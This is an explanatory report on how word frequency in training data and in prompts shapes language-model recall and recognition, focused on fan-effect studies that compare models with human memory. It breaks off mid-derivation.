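# Training Frequency and Prompt Frequency in Language Model Recall

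## What recall and frequency mean for a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers train a model by running a very large body of text, called the corpus, through the program and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit that text. The weights then stay fixed, and a user supplies new text, called the prompt, for the model to continue.

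A word's frequency can affect a model's answer in two ways. The word may have occurred often in the training data (training frequency), and it may occur often in the prompt (prompt frequency). Researchers have varied one or the other, and occasionally both, to find out how much each matters and whether an answer repeats something from training or follows from the prompt.

### From text to probabilities

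Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens x₁ to xₜ, a model outputs P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), a probability for each token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of Poland is", most of the probability should fall on "Warsaw". The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

Experimenters often look at these probabilities instead of the finished answer, because a probability can change a lot before the answer does. With two candidate answers A and B, a convenient measure is the log-odds, log[P(A)/P(B)]. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, and equal probabilities give zero. The measure ignores the rest of the vocabulary, though. A model that gives A a probability of 0.0008 and B 0.0002 also scores 1.39, but it would almost certainly write something else.

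### Two routes to an answer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token position and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. Writing h for the numbers at all positions, and leaving out some rescaling, one layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h_new = h′ + MLP(h′).

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes a rough division of labour between attention and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information from one position to another, while the MLP processes each position separately and often retrieves stored facts.

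This gives a model two ways to produce "Warsaw". If the prompt is only "The capital of Poland is", the answer is not in the text and has to come from the weights. Parametric memory is what a model can produce in this way. If the prompt has already stated the capital, attention can copy the word from there.

The simplest copying mechanism is the induction head, a pattern of attention that models acquire in ordinary training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes how it works on a text of the form A, B, …, A. First, attention in one layer copies the identity of A into the next position, which holds B. When A appears again, attention in a later layer attends to the position marked as following A, and the model predicts B as the next token. One layer could not do this, because B and the second A initially share no information.

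To look up information in its context, the model computes a query at each position, scores it against a key from each position it can read from there, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. So if several earlier passages match, the weight is divided among them.

Researchers call it in-weights learning when a model answers from its weights, and in-context learning when it answers from the prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) starts from this contrast. The two can conflict. If the prompt begins with "The capital of Poland is Kraków", the memorised answer is Warsaw, but the answer from the prompt is Kraków. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) treats both as core capacities of a language model, and notes that people usually want the model to follow the prompt when they conflict.

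The routes are not fully separate. The model learned to copy during training, so copying also depends on the weights. Retrieving a fact uses attention as well as MLPs, according to earlier work reviewed in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026). In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) suspects that attention weights also hold knowledge, because her group could remove most of the MLP neurons it examined without changing a model's predictions much. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may find one pathway that contributes to a behaviour and miss others.

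Some cases depend on both the weights and the prompt. Given the prompt "France: euro. Japan: yen. Poland:", a model has to get the right continuation, "złoty", from its weights, but only the prompt shows that the question is about currencies and not capitals. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) calls this contextual recall.

### Recall and recognition

Psychologists distinguish recall, in which a person produces an item from memory, from recognition, in which the person sees an item and judges whether it appeared before. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) applies both terms to language models. Its recognition test gives the model a study list and then a series of items to judge, some from the list (targets) and some not (foils). Accepting a target is a hit, and accepting a foil is a false alarm. Both rates matter because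 a model that answered "yes" to every item would have a perfect hit rate.

To make a yes-or-no judgement, a language model chooses between a couple of tokens, whereas to produce an answer it must choose from its whole vocabulary, possibly for several tokens in a row, and can go wrong at each one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, offer this as a likely reason why models often verify a fact more reliably than they generate it. Their questions test facts stored in the weights ("Is Paris the capital of France?"). A question about a list in the prompt is also recognition, but it tests the model's use of the prompt.

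Papers sometimes use "recall" for tasks that test recognition, as this report defines it. *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect* (Roberts, Moore and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses the word for a task in which the model classifies an item as "present" or "absent".

The distinction between recall and recognition matters because word frequency affects them differently in people. Meier, Rey-Mermet and colleagues (2013), in *Recognition memory across the lifespan*, explain in their review of earlier work that common words are easier to recall than rare ones but harder to recognise. People more often wrongly accept a common word that was never on the list because it already seems familiar. Festag, Tarantini and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancy attribution depends on retrieval context*, separate the familiarity a word has built up over a lifetime from the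 extra familiarity it gains by appearing in the experiment, which they take to be larger for rare words. Training frequency and prompt frequency loosely resemble these two kinds of familiarity, which is a reason to test models in the same way but not evidence of what the tests will find.

### Frequency in the training data

The simplest measure of frequency is a corpus count. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) count 441 million occurrences of "China" and 6.8 million of "Luxembourg" in the main training corpus of OLMo-2, a family of models with openly published training data. Such counts follow a Zipfian distribution, in which a few names are very common and most are rare.

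Even this simple count requires deciding how to treat variants of a name. Chan and colleagues add them together, so "U.S.A." and "United States" count toward one total. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, keep separate totals for the person or thing and for each of its names. For example, the footballer Pelé is famous, but the name "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" is much less familiar.

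How often a name occurs also differs from how often a fact occurs. "Warsaw" can appear in thousands of documents that never mention that it is a capital. To estimate a fact's frequency more closely, researchers count co-occurrences, the number of times both names appear together. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counts a fact's subject, its object and the pair separately. Even the pair count is only an approximation, because a report on a football match in Warsaw may well mention Poland without saying that Warsaw is its capital. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, consider it very difficult to measure how often a fact really occurs in training, and Davidson and colleagues add that it remains difficult even with access to the full training data.

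A model's training on an item is best measured in exposures, the number of times the item has appeared in training so far. If developers train the model on the same corpus twice, every item's count doubles. If they stop halfway through the first pass, an item that occurs mostly late in the corpus has had few exposures, however often it appears in the whole corpus.

The training data for many models are secret, so researchers use stand-ins for training frequency. One is how often an entity appears in Wikidata, a public database of facts. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compared these counts with counts in a training corpus and found a correlation of only 0.29 on a logarithmic scale. Another stand-in is typicality, which is how good an example of its category people rate an item to be (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin).

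### Frequency in the prompt

On the prompt side the quantities are easier to control and also easier to confuse. Consider this invented list:

- The baker is in the library.
- The baker is in the library.
- The baker is in the library.
- The pilot is in the harbour.
- The pilot is in the museum.
- The pilot is in the garden.

"Baker" and "pilot" each occur three times, so they have the same prompt frequency. They differ in fan, which is the number of different studied facts in which a name or place occurs. The baker's three mentions are repetitions of one statement, so the baker has a fan of 1. The pilot's three mentions are in different facts, so the pilot has a fan of 3.

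When a model continues the text "The baker is in the", every earlier match is followed by "library", so each repetition adds support for that answer. After "The pilot is in the", the earlier matches are followed by three different places, and copying alone gives no basis for choosing among them.

Recognition has a related difficulty. In the foil "Is the pilot in the library?", both words are familiar from the list and only their combination is new, so someone who judged by the familiarity of the words would accept it. A fourth place for the pilot also does not look odd, because the list already gives the pilot three, whereas it gives the baker only one.

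ACT-R, a theory of human memory, puts the two influences into separate terms of one formula. Cao and colleagues use it to motivate their measurements, without fitting it to a language model. The activation of a stored fact i, which is roughly how easily it comes to mind, is

Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σⱼ Wⱼ(S − ln fanⱼ).

Bᵢ is the fact's own strength, which grows with repetition. The sum runs over the cues j in the question, here a person and a place. S is the greatest strength an association can have, and the weights Wⱼ divide a fixed amount of attention among the cues. If that amount is 1, each of the two cues gets a weight of one half. For the fact about the pilot in the museum, the pilot's fan of 3 subtracts ½ ln 3, or about 0.55. The fact about the baker in the library loses nothing, since ln 1 is zero, and it also has a higher B.

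The invented list deliberately keeps the number of mentions equal. In practice, giving the pilot another place usually also adds another mention of the pilot and another line to the list. An experiment that reports an effect of fan may therefore have also changed the number of mentions and the length of the list, unless its design holds them constant.

A prompt may also contain a record of outcomes, such as ten days of weather, seven of them rainy. If that record were the only evidence, a sensible forecast would follow the proportion and put the probability of rain the next day near 0.7. A model that answered "rain" with near certainty would be overconfident, even though rain was the most common outcome.

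| Quantity | How researchers measure or change it | What a result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus count | Search the training text for a name | Correlation |
| Co-occurrence count | Search the training text for two names together | Correlation |
| Typicality | Collect ratings from people | Correlation with a stand-in |
| Number of exposures | Train a model on text with chosen counts | Cause, in the model trained |
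| Repetition | Edit the prompt: add copies of a statement | Cause |
| Fan | Edit the prompt: give one name more facts | Cause, if mentions and list length stay equal |
| Proportion of outcomes | Edit the prompt: change the mix | Cause |

Corpus counts show only correlation because common names differ from rare ones in other ways. Chan and colleagues report that countries with more mentions also tend to be larger (a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales). A model that always named the more familiar of two countries when asked which was larger would often be right, and its score would look like knowledge of geography. Training a model from scratch breaks such links because the experimenter decides what is common. These models are usually small because training is expensive, while editing a prompt costs almost nothing.

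Evidence about prompt frequency tends to be causal while evidence about training frequency tends not to be, which makes the two hard to compare. They also lack a common unit, so it isn't obvious how many extra copies in a prompt should be compared with a tenfold difference in frequency in a corpus of billions of words.

### What "memorised" and "inferred" mean

Researchers use "memorised" in at least three senses. The narrowest is verbatim memorisation. The usual test, included in the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), gives the model the first part of a training passage and checks whether it reproduces the rest exactly. A model can pass this test without having stored the passage. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) distinguishes passages that a model recites because they occurred many times in training, predictable boilerplate that it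 can reconstruct from a general pattern, and passages that it recollects after seeing them rarely. Xiong and colleagues also describe a stricter, counterfactual definition, which compares a model trained on the passage with one trained without it.

A stored fact, unlike a memorized sentence, does not depend on exact wording. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) contrasts knowing that Paris is France's capital with remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France". Kirchenbauer and colleagues test for factual knowledge by asking a model questions about facts that appeared only inside documents in its training data. A wrong answer does not prove that the fact is missing, because the model may have encoded it and still fail to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*.

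The third sense is a learned bias, a general tendency that a model acquires in training without any particular text having stated the answer. For example, a model that favours more frequent names would say that France is larger than Brazil, because the OLMo-2 corpus mentions France more often.

An answer is "inferred at inference time" here if the model, with its weights fixed, derives it from statements in the prompt and does more than repeat a word from them. The phrase can be confusing because "inference" in this field also means running a trained model. Copying "Kraków" from the prompt uses the prompt but doesn't count as inferring the answer. Estimating a 0.7 chance of rain from ten days of weather would count, and so would working out that a series of examples is about currencies.

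One formal account treats this as reasoning about a hidden concept c, such as "these are currencies":

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | c, x) P(c | x).

The prompt x shifts the probability of each concept, and the concepts determine the answer y. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) lists this account alongside two competing accounts, copying and an implicit update during the model's computation. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) develops a version of the implicit-update account in which processing a prompt is mathematically equivalent to running the model without the prompt on slightly altered MLP weights, although no stored weight changes.

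A correct answer rarely shows whether the model retrieved, copied or inferred it, because all three processes lead to "Warsaw" if the prompt is truthful. Experimenters have to design prompts that separate them. They can state a false capital, so that retrieval and copying give different answers. They can also replace the familiar names in a reasoning problem with invented ones, as *MemoReason* (2026) does, which keeps the reasoning steps the same but prevents the model from using an answer it might have stored.

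## Fan effects from typical birds and from lists of people and places

Roberts and colleagues looked for effects of training frequency and prompt frequency in the same study. In both experiments, a language model read a list and then judged whether an item was on it. One experiment compared typical and unusual members of familiar categories such as birds. The other used sentences that placed people in locations, with some people and locations occurring in more sentences than others. The researchers concluded that both experiments produced the fan effect, which psychologists had discovered in people fifty years earlier.

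### The fan effect in people

In 1974 the psychologist John Anderson taught people sentences such as "The lawyer is in the park" and then timed them as they judged whether a sentence came from the studied set. They took longer both to accept studied sentences and to reject unstudied ones when the person or place appeared in more of the studied sentences. Anderson (1983) describes memory as a network in which a concept's fan is the number of facts linked to it.

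*A Model of Natural Category Structure and its Behavioral Implications* (Silber and Fisher, 1989) reprints the average times from these experiments. Each cell below gives the average time in seconds for targets, then for foils.

| | Person in 1 sentence | Person in 2 sentences | Person in 3 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in 1 sentence | 1.11 / 1.20 | 1.17 / 1.22 | 1.22 / 1.26 |
| Place in 2 sentences | 1.17 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.36 | 1.22 / 1.29 |
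| Place in 3 sentences | 1.15 / 1.26 | 1.23 / 1.47 | 1.36 / 1.46 |

People needed a quarter of a second longer to accept a target when its person and place each had a fan of 3 than when each had a fan of 1. This agrees with the ACT-R formula, in which a higher fan lowers a fact's activation, making the fact slower to retrieve.

Later research found that the two kinds of fan do not always matter equally. In 1991 Gabriel Radvansky and Rose Zacks reported a fan effect when one object occurred in several places, but none when several objects shared one place. Psychologists call this difference the differential fan effect. Radvansky and Zacks proposed that people remember situations rather than separate sentences. Three people in a park fit into one imagined scene, while one person in a park, a bank and a church requires three scenes, which compete when a question mentions the person. Anderson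 and Lynne Reder preferred to explain the difference by changes in the weights of the links.

How people organise facts in memory depends on the materials. Radvansky (1998), in *The organization of information retrieved from situation models*, found that participants organised facts such as "The pay phone is in the city hall" by location, in both recall and recognition. When the facts placed people in very small locations, such as a banker on a witness stand, participants still organised their recall by location, but their recognition showed a person-based pattern.

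Anderson's own averages do not show a simple advantage for persons either. Raising the person's fan from 1 to 3, averaged over the three rows of the table, adds about 0.12 seconds for targets and 0.10 for foils. Raising the place's fan adds 0.08 seconds for targets but 0.17 for foils, so it slowed people more than the person's fan did when they had to reject a sentence. These differences between averages are small and may be partly noise, but they matter for the comparison with language models, where the effect appeared only for foils.

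### How typicality could act like fan

The ratings in the bird experiment come from Eleanor Rosch, the psychologist who introduced the measurement of typicality. For *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (Rosch, 1975), 209 students rated 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories: fruit, birds, vehicles, vegetables, sports, tools, toys, furniture, weapons and clothing. The scale ran from 1, for a very good example of the student's idea of the category, to 7, for a very poor fit. The average ratings were very stable, with a correlation of 0.97 or higher between random halves of the students.

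Low numbers on this scale mean high typicality. Roberts and colleagues describe their results in terms of typicality rather than the scale's numbers, so a negative correlation below means that better examples received lower probabilities.

A typical bird resembles a high-fan concept in that it has a lot in common with other things. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, found that the most typical members of a category share the most attributes with its other members and the fewest with members of other categories. At first sight, a fan effect from typicality still seems unlikely, because high fan is a disadvantage and typical items usually have an advantage. For example, people confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a penguin is.

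Silber and Fisher noticed this apparent contradiction and proposed a resolution using COBWEB, a program that sorts objects into a tree of categories by their features. In their account, overlap within a category speeds up a judgement and overlap between categories slows it down. They treat every sentence in a fan experiment as a category with a single member. If the doctor occurs in three sentences, three categories overlap, which slows the judgement. The fan effect would then be a special case of typicality.

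Suppose their simulation program has learned one sentence about a doctor, one about a church and two about a park, and has to reject "The doctor is in the park". It searches from "doctor" and "park" at the same time. The search from "doctor" ends after one step, but the search from "park" takes two, so the rejection takes two units of time. Rejecting "The doctor is in the church" takes only one. Over the whole design, 33 of the simulation's 36 comparisons between conditions went in the expected direction, the same number as in the human data. To get this result, the researchers had to add parallel search to the program, which their earlier typicality simulations had not needed. They report that the typicality results stay similar when it is added.

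The argument extends to a list of birds if the question is about the list. Robins' resemblance to sparrows helps in answering "Is a robin a bird?" But answering "Was robin on the list?" requires telling robin apart from the other listed birds, so the same resemblance should get in the way. It follows that a model should be less confident about typical items, which is the prediction Roberts and colleagues tested. The prediction is coherent, but it rests on similarity and doesn't require typical birds to be more frequent in anybody's experience.

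### Half of each category, listed once

For each trial, Roberts and colleagues picked half of a category's items at random and listed them once each in the prompt, separated by commas. They put instructions to answer "present" or "absent" before the list and two solved examples after it. The paper prints a prompt with 27 birds. Its examples mark magpie as present and kingfisher as absent, and the prompt ends with "According to the list, robin is". Robin is not in the list, so the correct answer is "absent". The researchers recorded the model's probabilities for both words.

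This design holds prompt frequency fixed for absent items, because each occurs only once in the prompt, in the question. If the model is less sure about a missing robin than about a missing penguin, the number of mentions in the prompt cannot be the reason. The model also cannot have memorised the answer, because the birds on the list were chosen at random. Training can still bias how the model judges the list it has just read.

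The researchers tested RoBERTa and GPT-2, both from 2019, and the larger Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and SOLAR, released in 2023 and 2024. All six are weak by current standards.

The researchers made 50 perturbed copies of each model by switching off a random selection of neurons in each copy. The method comes from *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. Each copy's selection stays fixed, so every question goes to the same 50 copies, much as it would go to the same participants in a psychology experiment. The researchers then took the median of the 50 probabilities. They repeated the procedure ten times per category with new copies and new lists, which produced roughly 6,000 medians per model.

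The copies guard against a result that depends on only a few neurons. All 50 come from one trained model, so they are not independent subjects. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* acknowledges that nobody knows how closely such a population approximates a group of people.

Four of the six models showed no significant correlation between typicality and probability, although Llama-3 had a slight one in the expected direction. Mistral and SOLAR showed the effect across a range of categories, giving lower probabilities of "absent" to the more typical items among those missing from the list. The researchers counted a correlation as significant if it was stronger than 0.3, which is a rule of thumb about size, not a test against chance. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 percent of the variation (0.3² = 0.09), so a model could pass this threshold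 even if typicality explained little of the variation in its probabilities.

The correlations also exclude some of the data. When the researchers plotted Mistral's probabilities for absent items, they saw a distinct group above 0.35 and scattered values below it. They called 0.35 the noise floor, assumed the model had classified the item as absent only in cases above it, and dropped the rest. The noise floor was 0.5 for Mistral's present items and 0.2 for both present and absent items in SOLAR.

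They used these cut-offs because Anderson measured the effect in correct answers. That is a fair reason to leave out errors, but the cut-offs don't identify errors. If the right answer is "absent" and SOLAR gives it a probability of 0.25 but gives "present" 0.7, the answer is wrong and still passes SOLAR's cut-off. Counting an answer as correct whenever the right word was the more probable one would have avoided this, and that rule could have been chosen without looking at the plot first.

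It is hard to tell whether the filter made the published correlations too weak or too strong. If a model assigned "absent" a probability of only 0.1 for a robin that was not on the list, that would be a fan effect at its strongest, but the filter would remove it. The correlations are too weak if most of the discarded cases were typical items like the robin, and too strong if most were unusual items.

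Another weakness of the measure is that each correlation uses the probability of one word, which can fall without any shift towards the other word. For example, a model might give "absent" 0.60 and "present" 0.20 for a penguin, then 0.45 and 0.15 for a robin. The probability of "absent" drops by a quarter, but the log-odds of "absent" against "present" stay at ln 3, about 1.10, because the model has moved probability from both words to other continuations. Log-odds would show whether typical items shift a model towards "present".

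### Why only for absent items?

The effect did not appear for items that were on the list. Mistral's correlations were positive, meaning it was more confident about typical items, and SOLAR's had no consistent direction across categories.

This surprised the researchers, who then proposed that finding a listed item settles the matter for a model, while failing to find an item leaves open the possibility that the model overlooked it. They compare this to searching a deck of cards. Someone who finds the card has no doubt left, but someone who doesn't find it will be surer that it is missing if the card is unusual, because an unusual card would have stood out.

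The explanation fits how attention works in a transformer. If "sparrow" is in the list, the model can match the word in the question to the same word earlier in the prompt. A word missing from the list has no exact match, so weaker matches to similar words may have more influence on the answer.

But the pattern differs from the human one, since in Anderson's experiment fan slowed people by similar amounts on targets and foils. A likely reason is that his subjects answered from memory, whereas the model has the whole list in its prompt. Roberts and colleagues know of no study in which people could see the list while answering. They suggest testing models on much longer lists, where a model might fail to find even items that are present. If their explanation is right, the fan effect should then appear for items on the list too. They could not run this test because no set of typicality ratings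 covers enough items.

The card analogy also doesn't explain why the absence of a typical bird should be easier to overlook. At least three explanations would produce the same correlation. The model may have seen the word "robin" more often in training, so that it seems familiar whether or not it was listed, much like the false alarms that people make with common words. Or the model may have learned that lists of birds tend to include robins, and so lean towards answering "present". Or the missing robin may resemble more of the birds on the list. The printed prompt includes a sparrow, a wren, a bluebird, a blackbird and a lark, but nothing much like a penguin.

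Only the first two are effects of training frequency. It may be possible to distinguish them from the third using the data. Each list was a random half of the category, so some lists must have contained more of the robin's near neighbours than others. If similarity is responsible, the model should be less confident that robin is absent from those lists.

### Twenty-six sentences about people and places

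The other experiment changes the prompt. It closely follows Anderson's design and uses 26 sentences, such as "The Nurse is in the Studio", built from 16 occupations and 16 places. Nine of the occupations occur in one sentence, four in two and three in three, and the places have the same distribution. The researchers drew the names at random from lists of twenty for every trial. A final sentence, which put the mechanic in the mall, was used for the examples and stayed the same in every trial.

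Random assignment is the strongest feature of this experiment. "Doctor" may be more common in training data than "mechanic", and "priest" is associated with "church", but a doctor who appears in three sentences in one trial may appear in only one in the next. These influences therefore average out over trials and are not correlated with fan, so differences between high and low fan come from the prompt.

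It is less certain which feature of the prompt causes these fan effects. The list always has the same length, but an occupation with a fan of 3 appears in it three times, so prompt frequency rises with fan. One could separate the two by repeating some of the fan-1 sentences three times and checking whether the model's confidence changes in the same way.

The queries also included names with a fan of 0, which did not occur in the list. Anderson's fans, as the table shows, started at 1. A model can reject a sentence about a surgeon when the list has no surgeon just by detecting that the word is new, but to reject a false sentence about a nurse who is in three other places, it has to check the combination of person and place. If the correlations run over all four values, as the design suggests, some of the apparent fan effect may come from the easy distinction between 0 and 1. The important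 question is whether the probability keeps falling as the fan rises from 1 to 3.

The researchers ran this experiment only on Mistral and SOLAR, again with 50 copies of each, and again set a noise floor after looking at the results. For absent items, the floor went from 0.35 to 0.3 for Mistral and from 0.2 to 0.45 for SOLAR. For present items, it was 0.4 for both. The correlations in the two experiments had the following directions.

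| | Typicality | Fan of the person | Fan of the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, absent items | Negative | Negative | Weaker than for the person |
| SOLAR, absent items | Negative | Negative | Positive |
| Mistral, present items | Positive | Not significant | Not significant |
| SOLAR, present items | No consistent direction | Not significant | Not significant |

The study's clearest result was for absent items, where every fan correlation was significant at the 0.01 level. When an occupation occurred in more sentences, both models were less sure that a false sentence about it was absent. This matches the direction of the fan effect in people, and the experimenters controlled the cause, which was the number of sentences.

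The place result is harder to explain. SOLAR was more confident that a person was absent from a place when the place had more people in it. Roberts and colleagues treat this as a disruption of the fan effect and consider it consistent with the finding that place fan matters less in humans. But Radvansky and Zacks found no effect of place fan, rather than a significant effect in the opposite direction. The card analogy can't explain the result either, because the model should be uncertain about absent items, so the fan effect should appear. In the human averages for foils, which correspond to these absent items, place fan slowed people down and had a larger effect than person fan.

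Word order might explain the difference between persons and places more simply. Every sentence in the list names the person first ("The Nurse is in the Studio"), while every question names the place first ("in the Park, the Doctor is"), so the last noun a model reads before it answers is always the person. Perhaps a model searches the list mainly for that noun, and would show a stronger place effect if the question ended with the place. Reversing the order in half the trials would test this. The researchers propose replacing occupations with personal names, which identify an individual more clearly and should strengthen the difference if models keep track of situations as people seem to.

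### Whether the two effects are the same

Roberts and colleagues conclude that the fan effect is consistent whether it comes from the prompt or from training, and that this supports Silber and Fisher's view of fan as a kind of typicality. In one experiment, two models gave absent items lower probabilities when the items were more typical; in the other, they did so when a person occurred in more sentences. But two different causes can easily lower the same probability.

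If typicality and fan work through the same mechanism, models that lack one effect should tend to lack the other. The experiments did not test this, because the researchers left the four models with no significant typicality effect out of the people-and-places experiment. A clear fan effect in Llama-2 or GPT-2 would have counted against a common mechanism. The two remaining models are closely related, because SOLAR's developers built it from Mistral, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated models.

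Typicality may not be a good measure of training frequency. The paper's practical advice moves from one to the other, warning that models may have trouble with items that occur often in pretraining data, but it includes no word counts from any training corpus. The two quantities surely overlap, but they differ in some familiar cases. People recognise a robin as a bird faster than a chicken, yet "chicken" is probably the more common word because of cooking. "Turkey", which is on the printed list of birds, is also the name of a country. Rosch's students judged how well an item matched their idea of a category, not how often they came across it. For models with open training data, replacing the ratings with corpus counts, or using both in one analysis, would be a fairly easy improvement.

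As for which source of frequency matters more, the study has no answer, because no trial varied both. The correlations cannot stand in for one. The correlation between a predictor x and a probability y is

r = b · (sₓ / s_y),

where b is the change in y for one unit of x, and sₓ and s_y are the standard deviations of the two. So r depends on how widely the experimenter spread the predictor. Typicality ratings run from 1 to 7 across some 60 items per category. Fan runs from 0 to 3, and more than half of the listed names have a fan of 1. Had the researchers used a wider range of fans, as Cao and colleagues later did with up to 20 facts per name in order to compare explanations of the effect, r could have changed even if each additional fact had exactly the same influence.

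A direct comparison would need to vary both factors in one list. The list could include typical and unusual birds, some in one sentence and some in three, and the model would then judge new sentences about them. The experimenter could measure how many extra mentions of a penguin make the model as uncertain about it as about a robin. This would put the two kinds of frequency on a common scale, at least for this task, and show whether their effects add up or one matters less when the other is high.

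Finally, the effects may be too small to matter in practice. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that the effects may be weak compared with the probabilities, and that it is unclear whether models fail at recall in the way a fan effect would predict. For example, a drop in the probability of "absent" from 0.9 to 0.8 would count towards their correlations without changing any answer.

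## Lists with up to twenty facts per name in GPT-4.1

When a name occurs in enough different facts, a language model becomes less sure and also starts making mistakes. In the November 2026 version of their paper, Cao and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, on lists in which a name could appear in up to 20 facts. The model recognised nearly every fact on its list, but when names appeared in 20 facts, it also accepted more than half of the false statements.

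### Invented names and 9,800 test items

The facts placed objects in locations. Cao and colleagues generated nonsense names for both, so no object was familiar or had a usual place, as a priest has a church. This removes most of the influence of training frequency, though training still shapes how a model reads random strings and how readily it answers "old". Strange names alone don't seem to make the task much harder. In another test, the researchers replaced each name in a list of people and places with a random string of the same length ("library" might become "s3mc01m"), and GPT-4's accuracy barely changed.

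The seven fan levels were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 12 and 20. Each level had 20 objects and 20 locations, so a fan of n required 20n facts, from 20 at fan 1 to 400 at fan 20. The seven levels had 980 facts in total. Every fact appeared once. The foils recombined names from the list, so none contained a new word. Five replications, each with new names and lists, produced 9,800 probes, or test items.

For each probe, the researchers calculated the log-odds of "old" against "new" from the model's next-token probabilities. They counted the answer as "old" if the log-odds were above zero, whatever word the model produced. Unlike the noise floors that Roberts and colleagues used in 2024, this cut-off doesn't depend on the results.

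### Hits stay high while false alarms rise

The hit rate stayed between 0.970 and 0.988 at every fan level. The other measures changed a great deal.

| | Fan 1 | Fan 20 |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 0.169 | 0.525 |
| Mean log-odds for foils | about −4.7 | about 0 |
| Mean log-odds for targets | about 6.6 | about 8.3 |
| Accuracy | 0.893 | 0.740 |

A log-odds of −4.7 means odds of about 110 to 1 against "old". At fan 20, the model's odds were about even, on average, for facts that were not on the list, while its odds in favor of "old" for facts on the list had risen from about 700 to 1 to about 4,000 to 1.

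The accuracies don't follow exactly from the hit and false-alarm rates. With equal numbers of targets and foils, accuracy would be the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate, which is at least 0.900 at fan 1 and at most 0.732 at fan 20. Unequal numbers could explain the difference. Fan 1 had 100 targets over the five replications, and 100 foils could not produce a false-alarm rate of 0.169. If there were 124 foils, 97 hits and 21 false alarms would give exactly the published rates, and accuracy would be 200 out of 224, or 0.893. So the accuracies probably use the log-odds, as the rates do, rather than the words the model produced.

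The twenty objects and twenty locations at fan 20 make 400 pairs, and all 400 were on the list, so none could serve as a foil. A fan-20 foil must therefore combine a fan-20 name with a name from a lower level. The false-alarm rate of 0.525 is for these mixed pairs.

### What ACT-R predicts

In the ACT-R formula, the strength of the association between a name j and a fact i is

Sⱼᵢ = S − ln fanⱼ.

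Link, Frassinelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Connection Between Associative Memory and Semantic Similarity*, explain the reasoning behind this. The strength is meant to measure how much the name j raises the probability that someone needs the fact i:

Sⱼᵢ = ln[P(i | j) / P(i)].

If memory holds N facts and each is equally likely to be needed, P(i) is 1/N. Once the name j has come up, only the facts about j remain candidates, so P(i | j) is 1/fanⱼ. The strength is then ln N − ln fanⱼ, where ln N is S. In practice, according to *Parsing Model and a Rational Theory of Memory*, modellers usually choose an S large enough to keep the strength positive.

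The strength is S at fan 1 and S − 3.0 at fan 20. If the object and the location each have a fan of 20 and each get half the attention, the fact's activation also falls by 3.0. Nothing offsets this fall, because every fact appeared once and the facts' own strengths are therefore equal.

ACT-R interprets activation as the log-odds that a memory is needed, so Cao and colleagues propose comparing it directly with the model's log-odds. On that scale, the evidence for targets should have fallen from 6.6 to about 3.6, but it rose to 8.3. This rise counts against ACT-R. "Needed" and "old" are different judgements and their units may not match, but changing the units would not turn the predicted fall into a rise. The high hit rate alone would not count against ACT-R, because the model would still clearly judge a target with log-odds of 3.6 to be "old".

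ACT-R's prediction was reasonable for a transformer, where attention that could go to a single fact about an object has to be divided among twenty. Perhaps a fact that matches both the object and the location still gets most of the attention weight somewhere in the model. The experiment measured only answers and probabilities, and Cao and colleagues do not claim to know the mechanism.

People sometimes behave more as ACT-R predicts than GPT-4.1 does. Cao and colleagues compare their results with two older human experiments. In data from Wickelgren and Corbett (1977), raising the fan from 1 to 2 lowered hits from 0.98 to 0.90 and raised false alarms from 0.03 to 0.07. In data from Reder and Ross (1983), as in GPT-4.1, false alarms rose without a consistent fall in hits, going from 0.09 at fan 1 to 0.22 at fan 4. In a study by Link and colleagues, participants learned 24 Dutch sentences about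 people and places, and a higher fan made them less accurate on targets. It had little effect on accuracy for foils among the 46 people tested in the laboratory, which is close to the opposite of the GPT-4.1 pattern, but it had some effect among the 88 tested online. Misses were rarer in GPT-4.1 than in people, which is not surprising because it could still read the list.

### What global matching predicts

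*Global matching models of recognition memory* describes a different family of theories, in which a person compares the probe with every stored memory and combines the similarities into one value. The person accepts the probe if that value is high enough, without having to find any single memory.

A simplified version shows what this implies for fan. Suppose that each fact on the list adds 1 to the total if it matches both names in the probe, a smaller amount s if it matches one name, and nothing if it matches neither. If both names have a fan of n, the totals are

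target: 1 + 2(n − 1)s

foil: 2ns.

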